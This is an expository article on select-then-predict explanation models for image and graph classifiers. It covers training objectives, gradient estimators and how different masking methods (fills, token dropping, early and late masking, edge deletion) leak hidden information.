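# Select-then-predict explanations for image and graph classifiers

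## What a select-then-predict explanation is

A select-then-predict model classifies an input in two stages. The first stage selects part of the input, and the second predicts a label from that part alone. Someone who wants to know why the model gave a label can look at the selected part. Researchers first built such models for text, where the selected part is a few words, and later applied the design to images and graphs.

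If a model sorts photographs of birds into water birds and land birds, the selected part of a photograph of a bird on a lake could be the pixels that show its bill and feet, with the rest blacked out. If most water birds in the training photographs were on water, the selected part could also be a patch of the lake, which would show a user that the model relies on the background. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and a molecule is a graph whose nodes are atoms and whose edges are chemical bonds. For a model that predicts whether a molecule is toxic, the selected part of a thirty-atom molecule could be a nitro group (one nitrogen atom and two oxygen atoms) and the bonds within it.

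The selected part of the input is the rationale, and the rest is the complement. The selector is the network that receives the whole input and chooses the rationale. The predictor is the network that classifies from the rationale. The selector outputs a mask, which has one number per pixel, region, node or edge. A hard mask contains only zeros and ones, so each element is either kept or removed. A soft mask also allows values in between, which dim a pixel or weaken an edge. Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, argue for hard masks on images because a classifier can still read the value of a pixel that is too dim for a person to see.

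### The joint objective

Selector and predictor usually train together on a single objective. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write it in a general form:

$$\max_{\beta,\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q_{\mathrm{sel}}(s\mid x;\,\beta)}\Big[\log q_{\mathrm{pred}}\big(y\mid m(x,s);\,\theta\big)-\lambda R(s)\Big]$$

*x* is an input and *y* is its label. The selector, with parameters β, turns *x* into a probability distribution over masks, and *s* is a mask drawn from it. The function *m* applies the mask: it keeps an element where *s* is 1 and replaces it with a filler value where *s* is 0. The predictor, with parameters θ, then assigns a probability to the correct label, and the first term in the brackets is the logarithm of that probability. This term is zero when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches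 0. *R(s)* measures the size of the rationale, for instance by counting the elements kept, and λ sets how heavily that size is penalized. The two expectations average over the training examples and over the masks the selector might draw.

The size of an explanation depends on the penalty per region, which the designer sets. Suppose the predictor gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 from twenty regions of an image and 0.90 from five. The larger rationale gains about 0.054 in log-likelihood. With a penalty of 0.01 per region, its fifteen extra regions add 0.15 to the total penalty, so training favours the smaller rationale. With a penalty of 0.001, they add only 0.015, so training favours the larger one.

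No term in the training objective depends on what a person would have selected. The training data contain only inputs and labels, and the objective rewards the selector for any mask that lets the predictor recover the label, even if the mask's shape alone reveals it.

### From beer reviews to L2X and INVASE

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced the scheme for text in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. They wanted "short and sufficient" rationales, meaning a few words that lead to nearly the same prediction as the full text. Their main data were beer reviews with separate ratings for qualities such as appearance and smell. A selector, which they called the generator, gave each word a probability of selection, and a predictor, which they called the encoder, estimated the rating from the words drawn. A penalty grew with each word kept and each switch between kept and dropped words,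 so it was smaller for a phrase than for the same number of scattered words. They checked the selections against annotations of about a thousand reviews, and the model never trained on those annotations. For appearance, 96 percent of the selected words fell in sentences about appearance, compared with 81 percent for a model that used attention weights and 38 percent for a support vector machine, an older type of classifier.

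In the text version, a stronger network does not necessarily help. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan and Yu (2025) replaced the small recurrent network of the original design with the language model BERT. Agreement with human annotations on beer aroma, measured by F1 score (which combines precision and recall), fell from 41.8 to 32.0. They attribute the drop to BERT giving the words of a sentence vectors that are too similar.

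Two methods extended the approach beyond text by treating an input as a list of features, which may be words, pixels or columns of a table. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) proposed one of them, L2X, which starts from an already trained classifier. Its selector looks for the *k* features that share the most mutual information with the classifier's output, meaning the features whose values most reduce uncertainty about that output. Mutual information can't be computed directly for a large network, so L2X maximises a lower bound on it. It trains a new network to predict the classifier's output from the selected features, with the rest set to zero, and this network's average log-likelihood gives the bound up to a constant.

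That log-likelihood is the same as the first term of the joint objective. The fixed number *k* replaces the size penalty, and the labels come from the old classifier instead of the dataset. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) also treats L2X as likelihood training on labels drawn from a fixed classifier.

*INVASE*, by Yoon, Jordon and Schaar, dropped the fixed *k*, so the number of selected features can differ from one input to the next. The selector computes a probability for each feature, and a coin flip weighted by that probability decides whether the feature is selected. Training follows the actor-critic method from reinforcement learning, in which one network chooses actions (here, which features to select) and another scores the result. A third network, the baseline, predicts the label from the full input, and training subtracts its score from the predictor's. Jethani and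 colleagues explain that this subtraction makes the training signal less noisy without changing the objective for the selector and predictor.

### How gradients pass through a discrete choice

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which moves each parameter slightly in the direction that improves the objective. A hard mask makes this difficult because a small change to the selector's parameters usually leaves the mask unchanged, until some element flips from 0 to 1. The objective averaged over all masks does change smoothly, because it depends on the masks' probabilities, but an image with 75 regions has 2⁷⁵ possible masks, about 4 × 10²². Training therefore has to estimate the average from one or a few masks.

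Lei and colleagues used the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE. Write *f(s)* for the quantity in the brackets of the joint objective. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and so, for the selector's parameters,

$$\nabla_\beta\,\mathbb{E}_s[f(s)]=\mathbb{E}_s\big[f(s)\,\nabla_\beta\log q_{\mathrm{sel}}(s\mid x;\beta)\big].$$

The selector draws a mask, the predictor scores it, and the update shifts probability towards masks with better scores. This gradient estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, but it is noisy. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, note that its variance grows with the number of dimensions of the sample. This is a particular problem for a mask over thousands of pixels, because a single score covers all of them and doesn't show which ones affected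 it. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, report that in text models the penalties on the rationale can overpower this weak signal, so that the selector ends up keeping every word or none.

Jang and colleagues replaced the discrete draw with a smooth one, the Gumbel-softmax. To draw one of several categories with probabilities π₁, π₂ and so on, one can add independent noise *gᵢ* from a Gumbel distribution to each log πᵢ and take the category with the largest sum. The Gumbel-softmax swaps "take the largest" for a softmax with a temperature τ:

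$$y_i=\frac{\exp\big((\log\pi_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\log\pi_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

For a region that can only stay or go, with probability *p* of staying, this reduces to

$$s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right),$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and *u* is a random number from that same range. With *p* = 0.7 and *u* = 0.4, a temperature of 1 gives *s* ≈ 0.61 and a temperature of 0.1 gives *s* ≈ 0.99. The randomness sits entirely in *u*, so the gradient can flow through *p*. A low temperature yields masks that are almost hard and gradients that vary a lot from draw to draw. A high temperature steadies the gradients, but the predictor then trains on soft masks, from which hidden elements still leak through. L2X fixes the temperature at 0.1. It makes *k* draws over the features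 and gives each feature the largest value it received in any of them.

The straight-through estimator uses the hard mask in the forward pass and treats the threshold as the identity function in the backward pass, so the gradient passes through it unchanged. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) traces the method to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The resulting gradient is biased. It has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, but this isn't guaranteed when it passes back through more layers. Jang and colleagues also combined the straight-through estimator with Gumbel-softmax, using a hard sample in the forward pass and the Gumbel-softmax gradient in the backward pass.

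Newer estimators still trade bias against variance. In *Beyond ReinMax*, Wang and Bui (2026) measured a standard deviation of 7.4 in the gradient estimates of ReinMax, a less biased relative of straight-through, compared with 2.7 for plain straight-through. Their experiments trained generative models with discrete codes, so the figures may not carry over to selectors. Selectors still face the same trade-off, and a poor rationale may owe as much to the estimator as to the data.

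### Message passing on four nodes

A network for graphs cannot scan its input in rows and columns, because nodes come in no fixed order and differ in how many neighbours they have. A graph neural network, or GNN, works by message passing. Each node starts with a vector that describes it, such as the chemical element of an atom. In every layer, as Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Data Augmentation for Graph Machine Learning*, set it out, an aggregation function combines the vectors of a node's neighbours, and an update function combines the result with the node's own vector:

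$$h_v^{l}=\mathrm{UPDATE}\Big(h_v^{l-1},\ \mathrm{AGGREGATE}\big(\{h_u^{l-1}:u\in\mathcal N(v)\}\big)\Big)$$

Here *h* is the vector of node *v* after layer *l*, and 𝒩(*v*) is the set of its neighbours. *Graph Learning* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives a version in which the layer multiplies all vectors by learned weights, scales down each neighbour's contribution, adds the results and applies a nonlinear function.

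In a simple example without weights, a graph has four nodes. A, B and C form a triangle, and D is connected only to C. Node A starts with the value 1 and the others with 0. In each layer, every node adds its neighbours' values to its own.

| | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| After layer 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

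To label the whole graph, the network pools the vectors of all the nodes into one vector, usually by summing or averaging them. The sum here is 10, and a final classifier would take that number as input.

After two layers D has a value of 1, all of which comes from A, two steps away. Keeping only D then would still keep information from A. This is why early masking, which hides parts of the raw input, differs from late masking, which hides parts of the features the network has already computed from the whole input.

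A self-explainable GNN puts a selector in front of such a classifier. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) write the model as *g(G) = f(q(G))* in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*. The selector *q* gives each edge of the graph *G* a relevance score and keeps either the edges above a threshold or a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. The predictor *f* labels the remaining subgraph.

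### Terms for judging an explanation

The model produces these rationales as a step in making each prediction, whereas a post-hoc explanation comes afterwards, for a classifier trained without it. Vandenhirtz and Vogt object that post-hoc methods explain a complex model through a simplified approximation, and that it remains unclear whether the model behaves like the approximation. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to Find Them*, also give doubts about the reliability of post-hoc explanations as the reason for moving to GNNs that generate explanations during inference. However, Brinner and Zarrieß list lower accuracy among the common drawbacks of building the rationale into the model. L2X has a selector and a predictor, but it is post-hoc because the classifier it explains never uses the mask. It is an amortized explainer, a network that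 is trained once and then outputs a mask for any new input in a single pass.

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it shows what the model's prediction depends on, and plausible to the extent that it matches what people expect or have annotated. A patch of lake is an implausible explanation for the label "water bird", but it may be entirely faithful. The 96 percent that Lei and colleagues reported measures plausibility, since it compares selected words with human annotations. Faithfulness is harder to establish, which *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) attributes to the lack of known correct explanations outside synthetic data.

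Yuan and Yu hold that restricting the predictor to the rationale makes the explanation faithful. This is true of the predictor, at least with a hard mask on the raw input, because it never receives the values of the dropped elements. But the selector receives the whole input, and the mask doesn't show why it selected those elements. Brinner and Zarrieß use the term "dominant selector" for cases where the selector in effect determines the label and the predictor does little reasoning. Vandenhirtz and Vogt call their model faithful by design, but they also measure how its predictions change when they delete and restore the selected pixels.

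Such tests probe sufficiency and necessity. A rationale is sufficient if the prediction survives changes to the complement, and necessary if it does not survive changes to the rationale. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues turn both into scores for a rationale *R*:

$$\mathrm{Suf}(R)=\exp\big(-\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{\text{complement}}]\big),\qquad \mathrm{Nec}(R)=1-\exp\big(-\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{\text{rationale}}]\big)$$

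Each Δ is 1 if a random change to the part named in its subscript alters the predicted label, and 0 otherwise. The degree of faithfulness is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is zero if either score is zero.

One of their examples is a classifier that labels a graph positive if it has at least one edge. In a triangle, a single edge is a fully sufficient rationale, because the label stays positive whatever happens to the other two edges. Its necessity is zero, because the label also stays positive if that edge is removed and the other two remain. The joint objective rewards sufficiency and small size but has no term for necessity, so when an input contains the same evidence twice, training will tend to select one copy and leave the other in the complement. Researchers also don't agree on one way to measure faithfulness. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and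 Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) showed that an explanation can do well on one metric and badly on another.

Three datasets are common in work on graphs. BA-2Motifs contains artificial random graphs, each with a five-node "house" or a five-node ring attached and labelled by which one it has. MUTAG contains molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria, and researchers commonly treat nitro and amino groups as the correct rationale. MNIST-75sp turns images of handwritten digits into graphs of at most 75 superpixels, which are small patches of similar neighbouring pixels, with edges between nearby patches.

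### What images and graphs change

A text that loses most of its words loses most of its content, because each word means something by itself, but neighbouring pixels in an image are nearly copies of one another. Vandenhirtz and Vogt show that a mask of evenly spaced pixels can hide 80 percent of an image and leave predictive performance about the same. The remaining pixels score well under the joint objective because they are few and sufficient for the prediction, but they are useless to a reader as a rationale because the same grid would work for any image. Vandenhirtz and Vogt therefore have the selector choose among superpixels, so that a bird's bill is kept or hidden more or less as a piece, and penalize the area that the chosen superpixels cover.

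Selecting a fixed number of elements works poorly for graphs, because one molecule may contain a single nitro group and another three, and the graphs in one dataset can differ widely in size. Removing part of a graph can also change how the rest is connected. Blacking out a pixel leaves every other pixel in its row and column, whereas deleting the edge between A and C in the four-node graph turns the triangle into a chain. After two layers the nodes then hold 2, 2, 1 and 0, and the sum drops from 10 to 5, although all four nodes are still there with their starting values. Zhao and colleagues point out that the usual edits to images, such as rotations and flips, have no clear counterparts on graphs, where it is uncertain which changes preserve the label. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) warns that a subgraph cut out as an explanation may fall outside the network's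 training distribution, and that several existing measures of sufficiency and necessity then stop working.

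## Hiding part of an image or a graph

A rationale can show what the predictor used only if the predictor had no access to the rest of the input. Whether it had access depends on how the model hides that part. A model can delete a word from a sentence, but it can't delete a pixel in the same way when the predictor is a convolutional network, the older standard type of image classifier. These networks slide small filters over a full rectangular grid, so every hidden pixel still needs some value. A model can delete nodes and edges from a graph, but if the network has already passed messages between nodes, the features of the visible nodes may include information from the hidden ones.

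### Black, grey and blurred fill

Researchers usually paint hidden pixels black or grey (the mean colour of the training images). Neither colour carries any information about the pixels underneath, but photographs rarely contain large flat patches with sharp edges, and a classifier trained on photographs responds to such patches as if they were part of the scene. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in photographs from ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, and tested the convolutional network ResNet-50 on them. As the black area grew, the predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions changed even when the patches covered the least relevant regions first. With a quarter of the image hidden, most predictions had little to do with the original class.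 Mean colour and random colours had much the same effect. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2023), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, plotted ResNet-50's accuracy against the share of patches hidden and took the area under the curve, which would be 1 for a classifier that was always right. With black patches, the area was 0.181 when they were placed at random and 0.340 when they covered the most relevant regions first. Hiding the object lowered accuracy less than scattering squares over the image, because scattered squares look like a maze or a crossword. Using grey instead of black for the random patches raised the area only to 0.240.

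Their own method, layer masking, raised it to 0.577 without retraining the network. It carries the mask through the network alongside the image. Before each convolution, it fills a narrow band on the hidden side of the mask's border with averages of the neighbouring visible values to avoid a sharp edge. It then marks an output as visible if at least one visible value went into it.

The outline of the filled area can also reveal the label, since a black shape covering a pair of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses. To measure this, Balasubramanian and Feizi compared masks that covered an object exactly with the same masks cut into four and moved to opposite corners. They found that the classifier used the outlines of sunglasses and obelisks when the fill was black or grey, but much less under layer masking. The fill colour could also mislead ResNet-50, which often classified a blacked-out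 prairie grouse as a black grouse.

Newer networks still have this problem. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labelled "tumor". After they blacked out irrelevant patches, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They correct such errors by replacing the classifier's vector of class scores *z* with *Wz + b*, fitting *W* and *b* so that predictions on masked images match those on the originals. This adds little computation, with 110 parameters for ten classes. However, they fit to the original prediction even when the mask hides the tumour itself, so the correction may partly train the classifier to guess.

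A select-then-predict model avoids much of this distortion because its predictor trains on masked images and adapts to the fill. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out, its predictions became far more stable under masking. But the mask's outline remains a problem. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 whose training images had included grey patches, and it still relied on the mask's shape for classes such as sunglasses and megaliths. The outline in their experiment came from a fixed annotation, whereas a trained selector draws its own, and its training rewards any outline that helps the predictor.

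Blurring the hidden region looks more natural, and Jain and colleagues found less missingness bias with it. But they could still roughly tell the class of completely blurred photographs. A blurred lake is still a blue area around a bird, so a predictor could use it to recognise a water bird while the explanation showed only the bill.

### Generated infill

A generative model can paint something plausible into the hidden region. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, start from what the classifier should output if it had not seen a region *r*. They define this as the average prediction over everything that might have been there:

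$$p(c\mid x_{\setminus r})=\mathbb{E}_{x_r\sim p(x_r\mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[p(c\mid x_{\setminus r},x_r)\big]$$

Here *c* is a class, *x*₍\r₎ is the visible part of the image and *x*ᵣ is a possible content for the hidden region. Nobody knows the true distribution of such contents, so a generative model supplies samples from an approximation. With a mask *z* that is 1 for visible pixels and 0 for hidden ones, the classifier receives

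$$\phi(x,z)=z\odot x+(1-z)\odot\hat{x},$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and *x̂* is the generated image. Black fill is the special case in which *x̂* is zero everywhere.

Chang and colleagues hid random pixels in 1,000 ImageNet photographs and compared six ways of filling them in. The classifier gave the correct class a higher probability when either of two trained generators filled the gaps than when the fill was mean colour, blur, noise or an average of nearby pixels. They note that the method is limited by how well the generator predicts what belongs in the gap.

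Balasubramanian and Feizi object that a generator may redraw what the mask was meant to hide. If a dog's snout is masked, the generator will most likely fill in another one. The generator has no access to the hidden pixels, so nothing leaks from them, but the predictor can now use a snout that isn't in the rationale. Similarly, a generator that has learned to associate ducks with water may paint a lake behind a duck standing on grass. The prediction then depends on what the generator has learned as well as on the selected pixels, and a user who looks only at the rationale cannot tell how much each contributed.

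### Dropping tokens

Hiding part of an image from a vision transformer doesn't require filling in the hidden pixels. The model cuts the image into patches, usually 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector called a token, which also encodes the patch's position. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 tokens. The attention layers, which let tokens exchange information, accept any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues hide a region by deleting its tokens before the first attention layer.

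As patches were removed by dropping their tokens, a small vision transformer mostly kept its original predictions, and when a prediction changed, the new class was usually related. Part of the advantage comes from the architecture, since the same transformer also did better than ResNet-50 when the patches were blacked out, though not as well as when their tokens were dropped.

Dropping tokens makes a transformer insensitive to the fill colour, but not necessarily to the mask's shape, as Balasubramanian and Feizi also claim. The remaining tokens keep their position encodings, which show which parts of the image were kept. A predictor trained together with a selector could learn to use that information.

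Dropping tokens also makes training harder, because a token is either present or absent, so the selector gets no gradient from its removal. Jain and colleagues could not use token dropping for masks that they optimised by gradient descent.

### Early and late masking

All the methods so far act on the image, or on its patches before they interact. Many attention-based classifiers instead process the whole image and apply the mask to the result. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023), in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, call the two approaches early and late masking:

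$$\text{early: } y=g\big(h(x\odot m)\big)\qquad\qquad \text{late: } y=g\big(h(x)\odot m'\big)$$

The backbone *h* turns an image *x* into a coarse grid of feature vectors, and the head *g* averages those vectors and outputs the class scores *y*. The mask *m* has the same resolution as the image, and *m′* is *m* shrunk to fit the feature grid.

Late masking leaks because a feature vector at one location depends on more than the pixels at that location. The area of the image that can affect the vector is called its receptive field. One convolution with a 3-by-3 filter has a receptive field three pixels wide, a second widens it to five, and ten in a row widen it to 21. Networks also shrink the grid between stages, which makes the receptive field grow much faster. In a transformer, a single attention layer connects every patch with every other. So even if a late mask keeps only the vectors on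 the bird, those vectors may already contain information about the lake.

Aniraj and colleagues measured the consequences on photographs of 200 bird species. They trained a segmentation network on hand-drawn outlines to separate birds from their backgrounds, and used its masks for both approaches. They tested the classifiers on the same birds pasted onto new backgrounds. The table gives percentage accuracy on these images for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and a vision transformer (ViT). "Frozen" means that they trained only the final layer.

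| | ConvNeXt, frozen | ConvNeXt, fine-tuned | ViT, frozen | ViT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 66.0 | 76.2 | 76.6 | 68.4 |
| Late mask | 78.0 | 78.4 | 76.6 | 74.8 |
| Early mask | 80.1 | 87.0 | 86.9 | 88.8 |

The late mask made no difference for the frozen transformer. It did help the frozen ConvNeXt, probably because convolutional features stay closer to the place in the image where they arose. When the whole ConvNeXt was fine-tuned, most of that benefit disappeared, and early masking was almost nine points ahead of late masking. In the smallest ConvNeXt, accuracy rose as the mask was applied earlier, from 77.2 percent after the last stage to 81.2 percent after the second-to-last and 88.0 percent on the raw image.

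These figures measure leakage only indirectly, by how much accuracy falls when the background changes. If the leaked background information agrees with the label, accuracy doesn't fall, but the explanation is still wrong about what the predictor used.

### Soft masks

Even an early mask leaks information if it is soft. Suppose two hidden pixels have brightness values of 200 and 100, and the mask multiplies both by 0.05. They become 10 and 5, which look equally black to a person but are still different numbers, and a filter with weights twenty times larger recovers the original values. Only multiplying by exactly zero removes the difference. A penalty that pushes mask values towards zero can therefore make the image look masked long before the information is gone.

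*Inherently Faithful Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, by Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), criticizes classifiers that discover object parts and weight the features of each part with a soft attention map, because a soft mask applied late leaks in both ways. Its alternative, iFAM, applies a hard mask to the input of a second transformer.

### iFAM step by step

In the first stage, a part-discovery method called PDiscoFormer processes the whole image. It compares each token's features with a learned vector for each of *K* foreground parts, then divides the token's weight among those parts and the background. Its training uses only class labels and general assumptions about part shapes, so the bird's location doesn't have to be labeled.

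iFAM then makes these weights discrete. Each token goes to one part or to the background, and merging all the foreground parts gives a binary mask *s*, with *sᵢ* = 1 if token *i* is visible. Since this step has no useful gradient, iFAM trains through it with the straight-through estimator.

The second stage is another vision transformer, which receives the image again along with the mask. In ordinary attention, each token computes a score for every other token, a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the token takes the weighted average of the others' vectors. iFAM adds a matrix *M* to the scores in every layer:

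$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D}}+M\right)V$$

The entry of *M* for a pair of tokens is minus infinity if the mask hides either of them, and zero if both are visible. *Q* and *K* are matrices computed from the tokens, and their products give the scores (this *K* is unrelated to the number of parts). *D* is the length of the vectors in them, and *V* contains the vectors to be averaged. Suppose a visible token has scores of 2 and 1 for two visible tokens and 3 for a hidden one. An ordinary softmax gives them weights of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. Adding minus infinity to the hidden token's score makes its weight exactly zero, and the visible tokens get 0.73 and 0.27. The values of the hidden patch cannot reach the visible tokens in any layer.

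During training, iFAM also removes whole parts at random, with a probability of 0.3 in the best setting. This keeps the second stage from depending on one informative part and lets the selector learn from the other parts too.

Aniraj and colleagues tested iFAM on Waterbirds, where the task is to tell water birds from land birds. In training, 95 percent of water birds appear on water and 95 percent of land birds on land. The main measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across the combinations of bird type and background.

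| Method on Waterbirds | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early mask, ground-truth outlines | 99.2 | 97.2 |
| Late mask, ground-truth outlines | 95.7 | 84.0 |
| Early mask, outlines from a saliency detector | 98.6 | 95.2 |
| Late mask, outlines from a saliency detector | 95.3 | 83.3 |
| PDiscoFormer alone, 8 parts | 94.2 | 84.3 |
| iFAM, 8 parts | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| Fine-tuned transformer without a mask | 98.6 | 95.8 |

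The two rows with ground-truth outlines are the cleanest comparison, because the selection is perfect in both. Masking the input instead of the features raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points. iFAM came within 0.2 points of the perfect input mask without training on outlines. But the plain transformer in the last row reached 95.8 percent while seeing the whole image, so a mask can improve robustness only a little on Waterbirds. The gap between iFAM and a plain fine-tuned transformer is much wider on the 200-species version with new backgrounds, where they scored 86.2 and 68.4 percent.

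ImageNet-9 tests the same thing on nine broad classes. One version of its test images puts each object on a background from its own class, and another uses a background from a random class. iFAM's accuracy was 2.4 points lower with random-class backgrounds (91.1 versus 93.5 percent), while the accuracy of an unmasked transformer with the same pretraining was 6.0 points lower (87.1 versus 93.1 percent).

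Replacing iFAM's hard masks with soft ones lowered accuracy on the 200-species test by only 0.4 points. On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs with misleading surroundings, it lowered worst-group accuracy by 2.3 points. Removing the second stage, which leaves only PDiscoFormer's late masking, reduced these scores by 10.1 and 13.1 points respectively. Late masking therefore hurt accuracy much more than soft masks did. Soft masks are still a problem for explanation, because a predictor can use dimmed patches without making more mistakes.

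A hard early mask can still select misleading regions. When iFAM used eight parts on MetaShift, one part covered indoor furnishings, which are common in the cat photographs, and worst-group accuracy fell to 78.8 percent from 88.6 percent with four parts. Because users can see the parts, Aniraj and colleagues could find this one and remove it without retraining, which raised worst-group accuracy to 81.7 percent. The design also requires a second pass through a transformer, which they estimate adds about 30 percent to the computation of a single pass if the visible tokens cover 30 percent of the image.

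### Deleting nodes and edges

In graphs, *GInX-Eval* (2023) describes two ways of hiding the elements outside an explanation: removing them, or setting their weight to zero. These can give different results. For example, if node C takes the average of its neighbours' values, and its neighbours are B, with a value of 4, and a hidden node D, then setting D's value to zero gives C an average of 2, because D still counts as a neighbour, while deleting D gives 4. Zero may also be as unnatural an input as a black square in an image. If each atom's vector has a single 1 that marks its chemical element, an atom with only zeros belongs to no element.

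*BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph networks, uses a method similar to infill. It replaces the features outside the explanation with random values drawn from the whole dataset and checks whether the prediction stays nearly the same. Each value is realistic, but the combination may not be, because the values are drawn without regard to which atoms can bond. For explanations that contain only nodes or edges, *BAGEL* removes the other nodes or edges and leaves the features intact.

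Deleting edges is common in self-explainable GNNs, whose selectors often score edges, but an edge mask cuts a node off from its neighbours without removing the node. The usual pooling step, as given in *Graph Rationalization with Environment-based Augmentations* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), takes in the vectors of all nodes, so an isolated node still adds its own features to the pooled vector. To prevent this, the model has to drop every node that has lost all its edges, or leave such nodes out of the pooling.

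### Masking after message passing

The graph version of late masking runs message passing on the whole graph and then masks the node vectors. For example, in the path A–B–C–D–E, the rationale might be A, B and C. Node E starts with the value 1 and the others with 0. In each of two rounds, every node adds its neighbours' values to its own. After the first round, D and E both hold 1. In the second round, C receives 1 from D, so C still holds a value that came from E after D and E are masked.

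The table compares the ways of hiding D and E. A dash means that the node doesn't enter the sum.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Sum the classifier receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Nodes D and E deleted first | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Edges C–D and D–E deleted first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Vectors of D and E masked after two rounds | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | – | 1 |

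If E had started with 0, every number in the table would be 0. Under both edge deletion and late masking, the sum therefore depends on E's value and the classifier can use it, although the user would see the rationale A–B–C. Only deleting the nodes before the first round hides E completely. Each further round extends the leak by one edge, so a few rounds can carry information between any two atoms in a small molecule.

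Soft edge weights leak information the same way dimmed pixels do. If the mask gives the edges C–D and D–E a weight of 0.1 each, C ends up with 0.01 when E is 1 and 0 when E is 0. The next layer can magnify that difference.

Late masking saves computation on graphs. Liu and colleagues' model, GREA, multiplies node vectors by soft mask values after message passing, so it can recombine parts of different graphs without building and processing each combination. It is safer to cut out the selected subgraph and run message passing again on it alone. Even then, the predictor has to start from the raw node features, because any vectors the selector has already computed contain information from the rest of the graph.

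## Masks and subgraphs that explain an already trained classifier

Most classifiers have no selector, and their owners may not want to replace them. A post-hoc method takes such a classifier *f* as it is, with its weights frozen, and looks only for a mask *m* for a given input *x*:

$$\min_{m}\ \ell\big(f(\Phi(x,m))\big)+\lambda R(m)$$

Φ hides the elements that the mask drops, and *R* measures the size of the mask. The loss ℓ is small when the classifier gives the desired output on the masked input. Unlike in the joint objective, the predictor here is the finished classifier, so explaining it can't lower its accuracy. But the classifier has usually never trained on masked inputs, and a search that can choose any mask may exploit its odd outputs on them.

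### Searching for a region in one image

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, set up the search in two ways. Their deletion game looks for the smallest region whose removal destroys the score of a class *c*:

$$m^*=\arg\min_m\ \lambda\lVert 1-m\rVert_1+f_c\big(\Phi(x,m)\big)$$

Here *f_c* is the probability of the class, and the first term adds up how much the mask hides. If λ is 0.001 per pixel, hiding 100 pixels costs 0.1, which is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability by more than 0.1. The preservation game looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high:

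$$m^*=\arg\min_m\ \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1-f_c\big(\Phi(x,m)\big)$$

The smallest region of a photograph that is enough for a confident classification can be very different from the smallest region whose removal prevents one. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) shows this for a picture of seals. The sufficient region contains little more than part of one face with whiskers, and the classifier is still over 90 percent confident that it shows a seal. The region that has to be removed is much larger because it must cover all the evidence for seals.

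Both games go wrong if the mask is completely free. Fong and Vedaldi's search hid a cup from the classifier by adding fine swirls along its rim. In another photograph, it drew sharp marks in the sky instead of deleting the pole that the classifier had recognised. Such masks reveal a weakness of the network, but not what it uses in ordinary photographs. Fong and Vedaldi therefore optimise a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells and enlarge it to the size of the image. They also penalize differences between neighbouring mask values and shift the image by a few random pixels at each step:

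$$\min_m\ \lambda_1\lVert 1-m\rVert_1+\lambda_2\sum_u\lVert\nabla m(u)\rVert_\beta^\beta+\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f_c(\Phi(x(\cdot-\tau),m))\big]$$

The middle term is the smoothness penalty, β sets how strongly it penalizes abrupt changes, and τ is the random shift. The method usually hides pixels by blurring them and takes 300 gradient steps per image.

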